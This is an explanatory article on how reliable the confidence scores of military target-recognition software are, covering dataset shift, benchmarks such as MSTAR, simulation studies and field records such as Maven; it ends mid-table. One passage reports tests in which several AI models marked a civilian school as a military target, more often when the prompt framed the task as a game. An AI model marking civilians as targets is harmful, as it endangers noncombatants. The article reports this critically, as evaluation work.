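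The only new information this needs is the base rate. It might come from intelligence about the enemy's forces, or from the new images themselves. In a simple method that Moreo describes, developers start from the old error rates. Suppose the software called 90 percent of tanks "tank" in the test, and also 8 percent of other objects. In the new area it calls 12.1 percent of all objects "tank". If b is the new base rate, then

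0.90 × b + 0.08 × (1 − b) = 0.121

and b is 5 percent, less than half of what a count of the labels would suggest. A more elaborate method starts with the old base rate, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate, and repeats until the figure settles. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that maximum likelihood, the principle behind this method, outperformed two newer rivals when the scores were suitably calibrated first.

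These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the software's error rates. If the software now mislabels 10 percent of other objects instead of 8, the true base rate in the example is 2.6 percent. The correction also doesn't remove errors in the original scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that these errors stay the same size in log-odds. In the previous section's invented test, labels scored 0.897 were right only 75 percent of the time. Correcting 0.75 instead of 0.897 for a base rate of 5 percent gives 14 percent instead of 31.

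Even an exact base rate does not determine the correction. Tasche points out that many different adjustments produce scores with the right average, including giving every object a score of 5 percent. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment only if nothing except the base rate has changed, which a labelled sample from the new area can partly check. Ross and Minardi (2004), in *Discrimination and confidence error in detector-reported scores*, distinguish two roles of a score, separating targets from clutter and predicting its own accuracy. A change in the base rate harms only the prediction. A randomly chosen tank should still outscore a randomly chosen other object as often as before, so if the sample shows clearly worse separation, something else has changed too.

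### An average over desert and snow

A score can also mislead in conditions that the test did include. Suppose a test produces 1,000 labels with a score of 0.897. Desert scenes account for 900 of them, and 95 percent of those are correct. Snow scenes account for the other 100, and 42 percent of those are correct. In total, 855 + 42 = 897 labels are correct, so the recogniser counts as calibrated at this score. But for a unit operating only in snow, most labels with this score will be wrong. If the labels with this score came equally from desert and snow, 68.5 percent would be correct.

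Developers can repair this failure with old data if they recorded which scenes were snowy and have enough of them. They can fit a separate correction for each group, which would turn a score of 0.897 into 0.95 in the desert and 0.42 in snow. A hundred snow cases would give only a rough estimate, since the 95 percent confidence interval around 42 percent runs from about 33 to 52 percent.

The groups can also be the labels, as in class-wise calibration. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (Salamon, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) examined a program that sorts the proteins of bacterial viruses into 11 classes. When the program chose the class "minor capsid", it was right only 7 percent of the time. The researchers kept its raw scores on a scale of 0 to 10 so that nobody would mistake them for probabilities.

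Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, a formal version of calibration within groups, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about unfair treatment of people in decisions such as lending. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a small tolerance, on every group, including groups that overlap.

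Developers have to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can find a group on which the scores failed. If 1,000 labels are scored 0.897 and 103 of them are wrong, those 103 form a group with an accuracy of zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with rain forecasts. A forecaster gives a city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor complains that the forecasts for the two dry days were too high, but nothing distinguished those days from the others beforehand. Groups can also look miscalibrated by chance, since about five of every 100 perfectly calibrated groups will fall outside a 95 percent interval.

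A useful group is therefore one that the software or its operator can recognise when the label appears, such as vehicles in snow. They usually cannot tell whether a vehicle was repainted the night before. A group also needs enough cases. Five conditions with four values each make 1,024 combinations, so 100 labelled detections for each would require over 100,000 in total. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids treating every combination as a separate problem, but their guarantees apply only to groups above a minimum size. If the old data include no snow, the developers need labelled images of snow.

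### When the same vehicle looks different

A new sensor, viewing angle or season can change how every vehicle looks in an image, and a vehicle can also look different because it is camouflaged or a new variant. Zhou and colleagues list other changes that a radar recogniser has to handle, including unfamiliar frequency bands and resolutions, moved parts, partial concealment and jamming.

Such changes alter the likelihood ratio, which the base-rate correction treats as fixed. In the test, 87 of every 1,000 tanks and 10 of every 1,000 other objects scored 0.897. Suppose that under winter camouflage only 40 in 1,000 tanks get this score, while snow-covered trucks raise the rate for other objects to 60 in 1,000. With equal numbers of tanks and other objects, an object scoring 0.897 now has a 40 percent chance of being a tank. Recalibrating on the old data can't reveal this, because neither new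 rate can be estimated from those data.

A milder kind of change, called covariate shift, alters how often each sort of image occurs but not how likely a given image is to show a particular target. The move from mostly desert to mostly snow was an example. Tasche calls it "rather benign in principle", since an ideal classifier would need no adjustment. According to *Shift Happens* (2021), real classifiers can still underperform. Developers can respond by giving more weight to old images that resemble the new ones. In one method Moreo describes, they train a second program to tell old images from new ones and use its output to set the weights. Reweighting can't help with new images that are unlike any in the old set.

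The correct label for an image can also change, which researchers call concept shift. If an army starts hiding rocket launchers under the tarpaulins of ordinary lorries, the correct label for a picture of a covered lorry, which was always "truck", will sometimes be "launcher". This change can't be detected from the images alone, so someone has to find out what was under the tarpaulins.

Engineers cannot, in general, tell from unlabelled images which kind of shift they face, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and unlimited unlabelled images from the new place, nobody can work out the accuracy there without assuming something about how the data changed.

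Suppose half the objects in a test were tanks, and the software looked only for a long gun barrel. It detected one on 80 percent of the tanks and 20 percent of the other objects. It gave every object with a barrel a tank score of 80 percent, which was correct for that test. In a new area, it detects barrels on 32 percent of objects instead of 50. If only the base rate has changed, 20 percent of the objects are now tanks, and an object with a barrel is a tank half the time. If barrels are rarer but an object with one is as likely to be a tank as before, the score of 80 percent is still correct. Unlabelled images can't show which change has occurred, because they would be identical in both cases.

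Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method that predicts accuracy on new images from the share that score above a threshold fitted on old ones. It did well on standard benchmarks, but their proof implies that it must fail for some shifts.

The dependable remedy is to collect labelled images under the new conditions. Until those exist, records of how each image was taken can help identify images whose scores may be unreliable. In radar tests, Shaya (2026), *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that a recogniser with reference images of most vehicles at a new angle often mistook the remaining few for other known vehicles. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each new image with the nearest reference angle for every candidate vehicle, and passing the case to an analyst if the gap is large.

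### Objects outside the list

A school bus, like the bulldozer in the first section, has no correct label on a list of military vehicles but still gets a score. Suppose the classes are launcher, truck and tank, and the raw outputs for the bus are 3.0, 0.6 and −0.7. Softmax turns these into a launcher score of 89.7 percent. A real launcher with outputs of 9.0, 6.6 and 5.3 would get the same score, because the gaps between its outputs are the same.

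Recalibration cannot separate the bus from the launcher, because any formula that uses only the scores, including temperature scaling, gives both the same new score.

Better image processing does not necessarily solve the problem either. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested this with photographs of aircraft. With a stronger network, the system correctly recognised and accepted 50 percent of known types, up from 10 percent. But it also accepted as known 87 percent of the unknown types that scored at least 0.9, up from 48 percent.

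Chen and colleagues therefore look beyond the score and check whether the new image lies close to the training images of the proposed class, whether it lies closer to those than to the images of any other class, and whether its nearest neighbours have the same label. A serious failure on one check counts against the label even if the image does well on the others. In a test with bird species, this approach accepted 20 percent of high-scoring birds from unknown species, compared with 44 percent for a simple threshold on the score. But it also rejected 41 percent of birds from known species, compared with 24 percent for the threshold.

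Objects that resemble nothing in the training data can also score highly. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Far enough from the training data in a given direction, such a network behaves like a straight-line formula, so the gaps between its raw outputs usually keep growing. Doubling the bus's three outputs, for example, would raise its launcher score from 89.7 to 99.1 percent, and tripling them would raise it to 99.9 percent.

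*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class that provably receives most of the confidence when an input is very far from the training data. This offers little protection against mistaking a bus for a launcher, because the image of the bus may be very close to the training images of launchers.

Even a rough estimate of how many unlisted objects an area contains would help readers interpret the score. If 200 of 1,000 labels scored 0.897 belong to unlisted objects, and the score is exactly right for the other 800, about 72 percent of the 1,000 labels are correct. To make that estimate, people have to identify a sample of the objects the software labels, including buses and farm machinery that no one thought to list.

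Deliberate deception is harder to handle because the enemy decides what the software is shown. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that representative data are hard to collect because conflict is adversarial, and that systems may not perform as they did in testing. If a decoy reproduced everything a sensor records about a tank, nobody could tell the two apart from the image. With three such decoys for every real tank, a "tank" label would be right 25 percent of the time, whatever its score. Old data contain no examples of a new deception, so the information needed to detect it has to come from a different kind of sensor or from sources other than images.

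### Twenty frames of one vehicle

A drone circling a vehicle may return twenty frames, each labelled "tank, 89.7%". These are not twenty independent confirmations. If they were, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds that the vehicle is a tank by 8.71 for every frame. Starting from even odds, two frames would give a probability of 98.7 percent, three would give 99.8 percent, and twenty would give odds of about six billion billion to one.

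The same multiplication can undo the base-rate correction. Where 5 percent of objects are tanks, the probability that an object is a tank should be 31 percent after one frame. A second frame would raise the probability to 80 percent if it were independent of the first.

Successive video frames are not independent, because whatever caused an error in one is usually still there in the next. If a pipe on the roof of a truck looks like a gun barrel, it will still look like one a thirtieth of a second later. If twenty frames are identical, the last nineteen add no information, and the probability stays at 89.7 percent. Of 1,000 vehicles with such frames, 103 would be wrongly labelled twenty times in a row.

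The correct calculation asks what the second frame adds once the first is known:

odds after two frames = odds after one × [P(second score | tank, first score) ÷ P(second score | not a tank, first score)]

Suppose an object scores 0.897 in one frame, and the next frame gives the same score to 90 percent of tanks and 80 percent of the objects mistaken for tanks. The second score then multiplies the odds that the object is a tank by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, instead of 8.71. The probability rises from 89.7 to 90.7 percent.

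Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, worked on this problem with a robot that looked for doors and signs. They expect a robot standing still in front of a static scene to gain no new information after a handful of images. Their software learned how strongly detections from different positions depended on each other, and sent the robot to viewpoints where another image would add more information. *Matisse* (2026), which describes a system for building three-dimensional models from images, acknowledges that nearly identical views can still lead the system to overestimate confidence. The system discourages such views but does not model how they depend on one another.

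Developers can correct this failure with old data if the data include whole sequences with known outcomes. They can treat each sequence as a single case, give it one combined score and calibrate that score against what the vehicle turned out to be. This takes many different vehicles, because extra frames of the same vehicle add little information. If a test has 1,000 frames of 50 vehicles and the frames of each vehicle are nearly identical, it has little more than 50 independent cases. An observed accuracy of about 90 percent would then have a 95 percent interval from roughly 79 to 96 percent, compared with 88 to 91 percent for 1,000 separate vehicles.

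## What laboratory studies have measured

Most published research on recognising ground vehicles by radar uses images of the same fourteen vehicles. The images come from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection that an American military programme made in the 1990s and then released to the public. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) calls it the standard benchmark for radar recognition, the shared test on which researchers compare their software. The fourteen vehicles belong to ten types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer, so the available labels include a correct one for a bulldozer.

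### Near-perfect results on MSTAR

Under standard operating conditions, researchers train on radar images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15 degrees. One common version uses a single vehicle of each of ten types, with 2,747 training and 2,425 test images. The recogniser is therefore tested on the same ten vehicles it was trained on, seen from nearly the same angle. In *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, Sizhe Chen, Haipeng Wang and colleagues (2016) labelled about 99 percent of such test images correctly, with around 20 errors.

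Tests under extended operating conditions usually change one thing at a time. The radar may look down at 30 or 45 degrees, or the test vehicles may be variants of the types in the training set. Researchers also alter the images digitally, adding random noise or covering up to half of the target. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a recogniser at 17 degrees and tested it at 30, accuracy fell to about 96 percent. The error rate roughly quadrupled, even though the recogniser now had only four types to choose from. With unfamiliar variants, accuracy stayed between 98 and 99 percent.

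Those falls are small, but the test is an easy one. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf object mainly to the ground around each vehicle, which is so strongly correlated from image to image that a recogniser can often name the right type even if the vehicle is absent from the picture. If every image of one tank showed the same patch of rough grass, and every image of the truck showed smoother ground, a network could score well by learning the ground instead of the vehicles.

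Background clues would also make any measurement of confidence unreliable. On MSTAR the ground helps predict the vehicle type, so a recogniser that relied on it could give high scores that were perfectly calibrated on the test images. In a new place the same software would still give high scores, but they would be unrelated to the vehicles.

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by cropping the images tightly round the vehicle, but they crop to different sizes, and some crops still include ground. The test set-ups vary too. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, so scores of 98 percent on MSTAR in two papers may come from quite different tests. Researchers also know the test images in advance. A team that tries fifty designs and publishes the one that does best on those images has partly fitted its software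 to the test, even if unintentionally.

Even with a clean background, a near-perfect result would provide little evidence about a score like 89.7 percent, because most labels in such a test would probably score close to 100 percent. Suppose only 60 of the 2,425 labels scored about 89.7 percent. If the recogniser were calibrated, about 54 of the 60 would be correct, but the number could easily range from 49 to 58 (82 to 97 percent) by chance. The uncertainty would be even larger because the 60 images would show at most ten different vehicles.

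### Calibration in target recognition research

The 2026 version of the survey by Zhou and colleagues covers about 260 contributions to radar target recognition. It proposes judging a recogniser on accuracy, adaptability to new targets and sensors, robustness and efficiency. The list does not include calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and outcomes. Some researchers may still measure it, and military laboratories may do so without publishing the results. But the omission suggests that calibration is at most a side issue in the open literature, and an army that wanted published evidence on its recogniser's scores would probably have to take much of it from other fields.

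Recent studies that examine confidence closely tend to come from related problems. For example, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) used photographs of aircraft and birds to test high scores for unknown types. The 2025 tests of prediction sets on aerial images measured coverage, which is related to calibration but distinct from it.

*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tests software that uses images closer to those from a military sensor. The software combines optical and radar images and assigns a class to every pixel, but it does not detect vehicles. The researchers computed calibration error over the whole test set and separately for clear and cloudy regions.

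Some of the methods they compared were consistently overconfident in cloudy regions, where the optical image shows mostly cloud and the software has to rely on the radar. The researchers' own method did best, with gaps near zero throughout, but somebody else needs to repeat the comparison because the researchers were testing their own method against the others. The separate figures for clear and cloudy regions are useful whichever method is best, because a single average would have mixed the two, like the desert and snow scenes in the previous section.

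### What the classic studies found, and what later work changed

Research on neural network calibration grew quickly after Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper. Lane counts about ten new calibration measures a year since then, and 82 major ones in total. In one of the 2017 tests, a network that sorted images into 100 kinds of everyday object had an expected calibration error of about 16.5 percentage points. Temperature scaling, the one-number correction described earlier, cut that to about 1.3. The images used to fit and test the correction came from the same collection, which made a large improvement much easier to achieve.

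In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) degraded ordinary test images step by step with noise, blur and similar effects. As the images got worse, the networks made more errors and their confidence scores became less reliable. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked well on other clean images but much less well on degraded ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks generally worked best as the images degraded.

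Their result agrees with the theory in the previous section, and it still matters to anyone buying a recogniser described as "calibrated". It does not show how badly a particular current system will behave. In Lane's account, Minderer and colleagues later found that a network's structure matters more for calibration than its size. Their 2021 paper also reported that calibration worsens less under shift in newer designs than in older ones.

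Simple models can be overconfident too, so the usual explanation, that large networks memorise their training data, is incomplete. Lane cites work by Bai and colleagues showing that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can be inherently overconfident even when it has few parameters and plenty of data. Neither a model's size nor the amount of its training data is enough to establish whether its scores are reliable, so someone has to measure them.

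### Measuring detectors

Most of this research used classifiers, which receive an image that already contains one object. Researchers had to invent new measures for detectors, and the same score can be judged reliable under one measure and unreliable under another. Küppers and colleagues count a detection as correct if its label is right and its box overlaps the true box by at least a set amount. Kuzucu and colleagues use no fixed cutoff and compare the score with the amount of overlap.

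A detector might give a score of 0.897 to 100 detections, all with the right label and a box that overlaps the true one by 0.7. If a detection counts as correct when its overlap is at least 0.5, all 100 are correct and the score is about 10 points too low. If the score is supposed to match the overlap, it is about 20 points too high. A supplier who reports a calibration error therefore needs to name the measure, and a buyer can't compare two products whose errors were calculated with different measures.

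Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) argued in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that the evaluation methods then in use had led researchers to wrong conclusions. Several teams had built calibration into the training of detectors, which takes a lot of computation, and reported that this worked better than adjusting scores afterwards. Using better-designed adjustments and a fairer comparison, Kuzucu and colleagues found that adjusting scores after training, which takes little computation, worked better.

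### Robots trained in simulation

Real images of an enemy's vehicles in every season are hard to get, so developers are tempted to train on computer-generated ones. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, a 2026 civilian study by Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, shows how this can affect the scores. It tested two programs for search-and-rescue ("SAR") robots on 1,240 images, some from a realistic simulation of a disaster training arena and the rest photographs of the real arena.

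One program, a terrain classifier, labelled each small square patch as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a detector from the widely used YOLO family, outlined regions of the image and did not label anything that scored below a threshold.

| Program | Test images | Labels correct | Calibration error | Share of pixels labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | Simulated | 60.4% | 38.5 points | Not applicable |
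| Terrain classifier | Real | 58.1% | 40.3 points | Not applicable |
| YOLO program | Simulated | 54.0% | 44.8 points | 6.0% |
| YOLO program | Real | 98.5% | 3.5 points | 1.0% |

The terrain classifier's scores were far too high on both kinds of image. On the real images, the average score was about 98 percent, yet four in ten labels were wrong. This average is the sum of the accuracy and the calibration error, since the scores exceeded accuracy throughout. The researchers had also kept only patches in which one type of terrain filled at least 80 percent of the area, so the mixed patches in an actual scene might well be harder to classify.

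The classifier's calibration error was 1.8 points higher on real patches than in simulation. If every patch counts as an independent case, the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 0.5 to 3.2 points. But the 11,413 real patches came from only 72 photographs, and patches from one photograph share its light and camera position. When Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images instead, the interval widened to between −2.2 and 5.9 points, so there may have been no change. Reporting only the narrower interval would have suggested a loss of calibration that the data can't establish.

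The YOLO program seemed to improve enormously on real images because it labelled only a sixth as much of the scene. The pixels it still labelled were easy ones, with scores close to 100 percent and almost no errors, and the calibration error covered only those pixels. A detector that misses half the tanks can look well calibrated for the same reason. A robot that treated every unlabelled area as free of obstacles could still hit something, despite the 3.5-point figure. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore want testers to report both a program's calibration error and the share of the scene it labels.

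They also tried to correct the scores, with opposite results for the two programs. For the terrain classifier, isotonic regression fitted on simulated images cut the calibration error on real images by 82 percent, to about 7 points. For the YOLO program, temperature scaling multiplied the error on real images by 18, to roughly 63 points. Because 98.5 percent of the labels on those images were correct, an error that large means the scores had become far too low. The program had been badly overconfident on simulated images, so the correction lowered its scores, but its scores on real images hadn't needed lowering.

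These two results suggest that a correction fitted on synthetic images needs a test on real ones before anyone relies on it. They don't establish that isotonic regression is the better method, because the programs differ as well as the methods, and the classifier's errors happened to be similar in both settings, which helps any correction carry over. Kuzucu and colleagues did, however, find that a version of isotonic regression held up well across different kinds of images.

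Prediction sets did not help with the terrain classifier either. The standard method returned all four terrain types every time, as did a version that gives more weight to simulated images resembling the real ones, so the sets gave a robot no information about which terrain it was on. This happened because the classifier put nearly all of its score on one class even when it was wrong. The true class therefore often scored close to zero, like the remaining classes, and the sets had to include every class to contain the true one often enough.

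One method, adaptive conformal inference, did give useful sets at every level tested. It makes its sets smaller or larger depending on how often recent ones missed the true label, so it needs the true label soon after each prediction. That is possible in a test with labelled photographs, but an army may wait weeks to learn what a vehicle was, or never find out.

### Confidence and simulated hits

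None of these studies connects a confidence score with what a weapon does next. Karlson and colleagues attempted to make that connection in their 2024 simulation for the US Army. A detector drew a box round each target, and a simulated gun turret turned to aim at the centre of the box. The researchers then calculated the probability of a hit for five sets of detections at six ranges from 500 to 3,000 metres.

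Sets with higher average confidence scores also had higher hit probabilities at every range. This is to be expected, because when a vehicle is clearly visible, a detector tends to score it highly and draw its box in the right place, which gives the gun a better aimpoint. Greater overlap between the drawn and true boxes also went with better aim.

The connection between score and hits was weak beyond 2,000 metres, where the probability of a hit fell well below 10 percent. At those distances, other causes of error in the simulated shots outweighed error in the box. A vehicle scored at 89.7 percent would still have been missed more than nine times in ten. The score therefore could not be read as the probability of a hit, even in this favourable setting where the two rose and fell together.

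The evidence is also thin, because each correlation compares the averages of only five sets of detections, and five points can line up fairly well by chance. The targets did not move, which removes one of the main difficulties of gunnery. To hit a moving vehicle, the gun has to aim ahead of the box, and a detection that was accurate half a second ago may already be out of date. Karlson and colleagues limit their claim to stationary targets and their own system's settings, and they note that the sensors and changing image quality in a real turret would add further errors.

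### Models that state their confidence in words

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, can respond to a satellite image with "this is probably a tank, I am about 90 percent sure". Unlike the scores discussed so far, this figure is text that the model generates in the same way as the rest of the sentence. Its percentages for tank, truck and personnel carrier need not add up to 100, and a second request may produce a different number.

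Testers can still check such figures against outcomes. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did this with text questions. The models mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100 percent, often in multiples of five, and were overconfident. The study tested GPT-4 and other models of its time, and newer ones may do better or worse. It also didn't test vehicle recognition, so its results are a reason to be suspicious of such figures but can't be used to correct them.

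Research on such models in military settings has concentrated on what they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three of them select targets in a simulated conflict lasting several turns. The study counted how often they chose civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses, and it measured the average and highest civilian harm they accepted. These measures suit a study of legal and moral risk, but they do not record how confident a model was, so they cannot show whether a warning such as "I am only 60 percent sure" would have identified the bad choices.

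In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published a larger test, with 14 models from eight developers. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* describes three exercises, using synthetic drone images, a simulated battlefield survey and satellite pictures of the Iranian town of Minab. The Minab pictures, from 2024 and 2025, showed a school beside a military complex. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that a strike on the school killed more than 100 children on the first day of major American operations against Iran in 2026.

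Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of trials, or in 72 percent when the prompt presented the task as a game. Three OpenAI models never marked it without the game framing. With that framing, GPT-6 Astra marked it in 28 percent of trials, GPT-6 Luna in 34 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in 41 percent. EconoTimes reports 32 trials for each condition, so the difference between 69 and 72 percent is one trial. A model that marks the school in one trial out of ten could still, by Wilson's method, produce zero in 32. GPT-6.1 Sol's increase from zero to 13 of 32 is much too large to be due to chance.

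Neither EconoTimes nor NDTV mentions any measure of confidence in the test. The 69 percent is the share of repeated trials in which a model gave a particular answer, so it measures consistency, though it is easily mistaken for a confidence score. Researchers sometimes use such shares in place of a stated confidence, but they then need many places with known outcomes. The test used one school, for which the correct share is zero, so it can't show whether the shares are calibrated.

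Vals said that the exercises did not measure how accurately models would identify targets in a deployed weapon, or whether their answers complied with the law of armed conflict. It also considered general-purpose models too slow for live targeting at the time, and said they needed too much computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the test assessed image recognition, not competence in a real operation, and that the examples violated the company's rules. OpenAI's rules also forbid such uses.

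Vals was more worried that people would use these models to label battlefield footage and then train autonomous weapons on the labels. Developers would then be treating the models' mistakes as ground truth. Suppose a model marks schools beside barracks as military targets, and a developer uses its labels both to train a new recogniser and to test it. The new recogniser could repeat the mistake with a score of 97 percent, and the test would count it as correct. Its calibration error on that test could be close to zero. To find the fault, a person would have to check the labels against a source other than the model that produced them.

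Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting language models faster than anyone can test them for real-world risks. The leading companies mostly set their own safety standards, and according to the article, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions.

### What benchmarks cannot show about war

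The people who build a benchmark decide how common each object is in it. In the version of MSTAR with 2,425 test images, each of the ten types makes up between 8 and 11 percent. Vehicles on a supply road don't occur in those proportions, so a calibration error published for such a test applies only to the test's own mix of vehicles. It can still help in comparing two recognisers if both were tested on exactly the same version.

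The list of types in a dataset also limits which mistakes a test can reveal. MSTAR's ten types include no ambulances, buses or harvesters, so a test on it cannot measure how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a personnel carrier.

Measuring rare errors takes far more test cases than most laboratories have. If a recogniser makes no mistakes in n independent cases, testers can be 95 percent sure that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that it mistakes an ambulance for a personnel carrier less than once in 1,000 cases, they would need to test it on about 3,000 independent ambulances with no errors. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, software that encountered 20,000 ambulances over a long war would still mislabel about 20 of them.

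Most benchmarks compare a system's label for each image with a known answer, and an error has no consequence beyond a lower result. In war, a label sets off further steps, such as a second look by a drone, a call to another unit or an attack, and the damage from an error depends on which step follows and how quickly. A laboratory can measure how often labels with confidence scores of 0.897 are right on its own images, but it can't measure how many of the wrong ones a particular staff would catch before firing, because that depends on the staff, their other sources and the time they have.

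## What field tests and wartime records show

Field tests and wars involve real sensors and real staffs, which laboratory benchmarks lack. But the public record of them is thin and consists mostly of officers' remarks, press investigations and counts of the dead. The value of each case as evidence depends on what people measured, how they established what the targets actually were, and whether they compared confidence scores with outcomes. Of the best-known cases, only a US Air Force test includes that comparison, and its figures are rough.

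### An Air Force test with a new sensor

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental recogniser that had worked well in perfect conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the second task at "maybe about 25 percent", but said "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

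HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the target as a surface-to-air missile. The Defense One article mentions such missiles only later, as an example of objects that are hard to photograph, which may explain the confusion.

Simpson probably meant that the average score was about 0.90. If so, the scores were on average about 65 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error would have been at least that large, because it cannot be smaller than the gap between average score and accuracy, however testers choose the bins. The badly overconfident terrain classifier in the previous section had an error of about 40 points.

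Simpson gave no number of images and did not explain how the testers established ground truth. But even a small test could show overconfidence on this scale. If the program had labelled only 20 independent images and got 5 right, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy would run from about 11 to 47 percent, far below 90. This calculation assumes the images are independent, and 20 images of the same launch site from one overflight might amount to little more than a single case.

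The test can't show what caused the failure, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. To separate their effects, testers would have to try all eight combinations of the old and new conditions. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom the article cites, uses the term "brittle" for software that fails in conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Software can become brittle when too many of its training images come from one vantage point. Unlike developers of driverless cars, who can photograph more streets, an air force can't easily photograph another country's missiles from every side.

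Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and a simple example supports his view. Suppose a system forwards every label scored above 0.8. If its recogniser was right 25 percent of the time and scored its labels at around 0.25, the system would forward almost nothing, and its operators would soon notice that it was useless in the new conditions. If the recogniser scored them at around 0.9 instead, the system would forward nearly all of them, and three in four would be wrong.

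This evidence is a general's summary of one experiment with an unnamed program. It confirms that the failure described in theory, and in tests on degraded images, can occur with military data and can be very large. It does not show how often the failure occurs or how the recognisers now in service behave.

### Maven and human analysts

The public figures for Maven's recognition models measure accuracy, and none comes with the confidence scores that the models gave.

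| Models | Software alone | People alone | People checking the software's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, unfamiliar terrain | Under 30%, at times under 10% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Army test described in 2021 | 44% | About 85% | Over 95% |
| Tank recognition, reported in 2024 | About 60% | 84% | Not reported |

The first row comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps gave the figures in the second row, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The third row comes from Bloomberg, which also reported that the software's accuracy fell to about 30 percent in snow. No similar later comparison appears to be public, so these figures may be a poor guide to the models in use in 2026.

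The rise in the table from under 30 percent to 60 is not reliable evidence of steady progress. O'Callaghan's 44 percent was for precision, the share of the software's detections that are real targets, while the 60 percent seems to be the share of tanks that the software correctly identified. Both numbers could describe the same software. If a recogniser examines an area with 100 tanks, marks 60 of them and also marks 76 other objects, it has found 60 percent of the tanks with a precision of 44 percent. The tests presumably also used different images, and judging by the figure for snow, a change of scenery alone can shift accuracy by more than the 16 points between the two results.

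The 95 percent result is the most favourable to the Army's method, in which software suggests targets and people check them. Suppose the software marks 1,000 objects, of which 440 are real targets. If the analysts keep all 440, they must reject about 96 percent of the software's errors, keeping at most 23 of the 560 false targets, to reach 95 percent precision. That is possible with a good image and some time. O'Callaghan said the work took about an hour, compared with more than 320 minutes without the software, because nobody had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery by eye.

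He described the 95 percent as "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which may not mean precision. He also did not say how many targets the software missed. If the analysts looked only where the software had marked targets, they could have confirmed nearly all of its detections while missing half the tanks in the area.

A recogniser with a precision of 44 percent could still be used to direct analysts' attention if its scores showed which detections were doubtful. Checking whether Maven's scores did this would require the score and true identity of each object, which a military test could record. If the Army has such a record, it has not appeared with these figures.

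The Army's 2025 exercise Ivy Sting 2 was an even easier test, because the models had trained on derelict vehicles on a firing range and then had to identify those same wrecks. The ground truth was unusually good, since wrecks stay put and range staff know what they are. But the models could have recognised a particular hull, or the track leading up to it, without having learned much about tanks.

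The exercise tested whether a detection could pass through the new command software and become an order to fire, which seems to have been its purpose. To test recognition, the Army would need vehicles that were absent from the training images, along with some trucks and farm machinery that the software should not identify as targets. iHLS reports no comparison of scores with outcomes, and even a perfect match on wrecks used for training would be weak evidence of how accurate the scores are for other vehicles.

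### Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined what happened after the US military introduced Maven's models at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. It used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm and has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. The study compared the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. It could not compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, because the number of software-aided strikes is classified. The table gives the main figures from Bot Mutiny's summary, and its last row is calculated from them by division.

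| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
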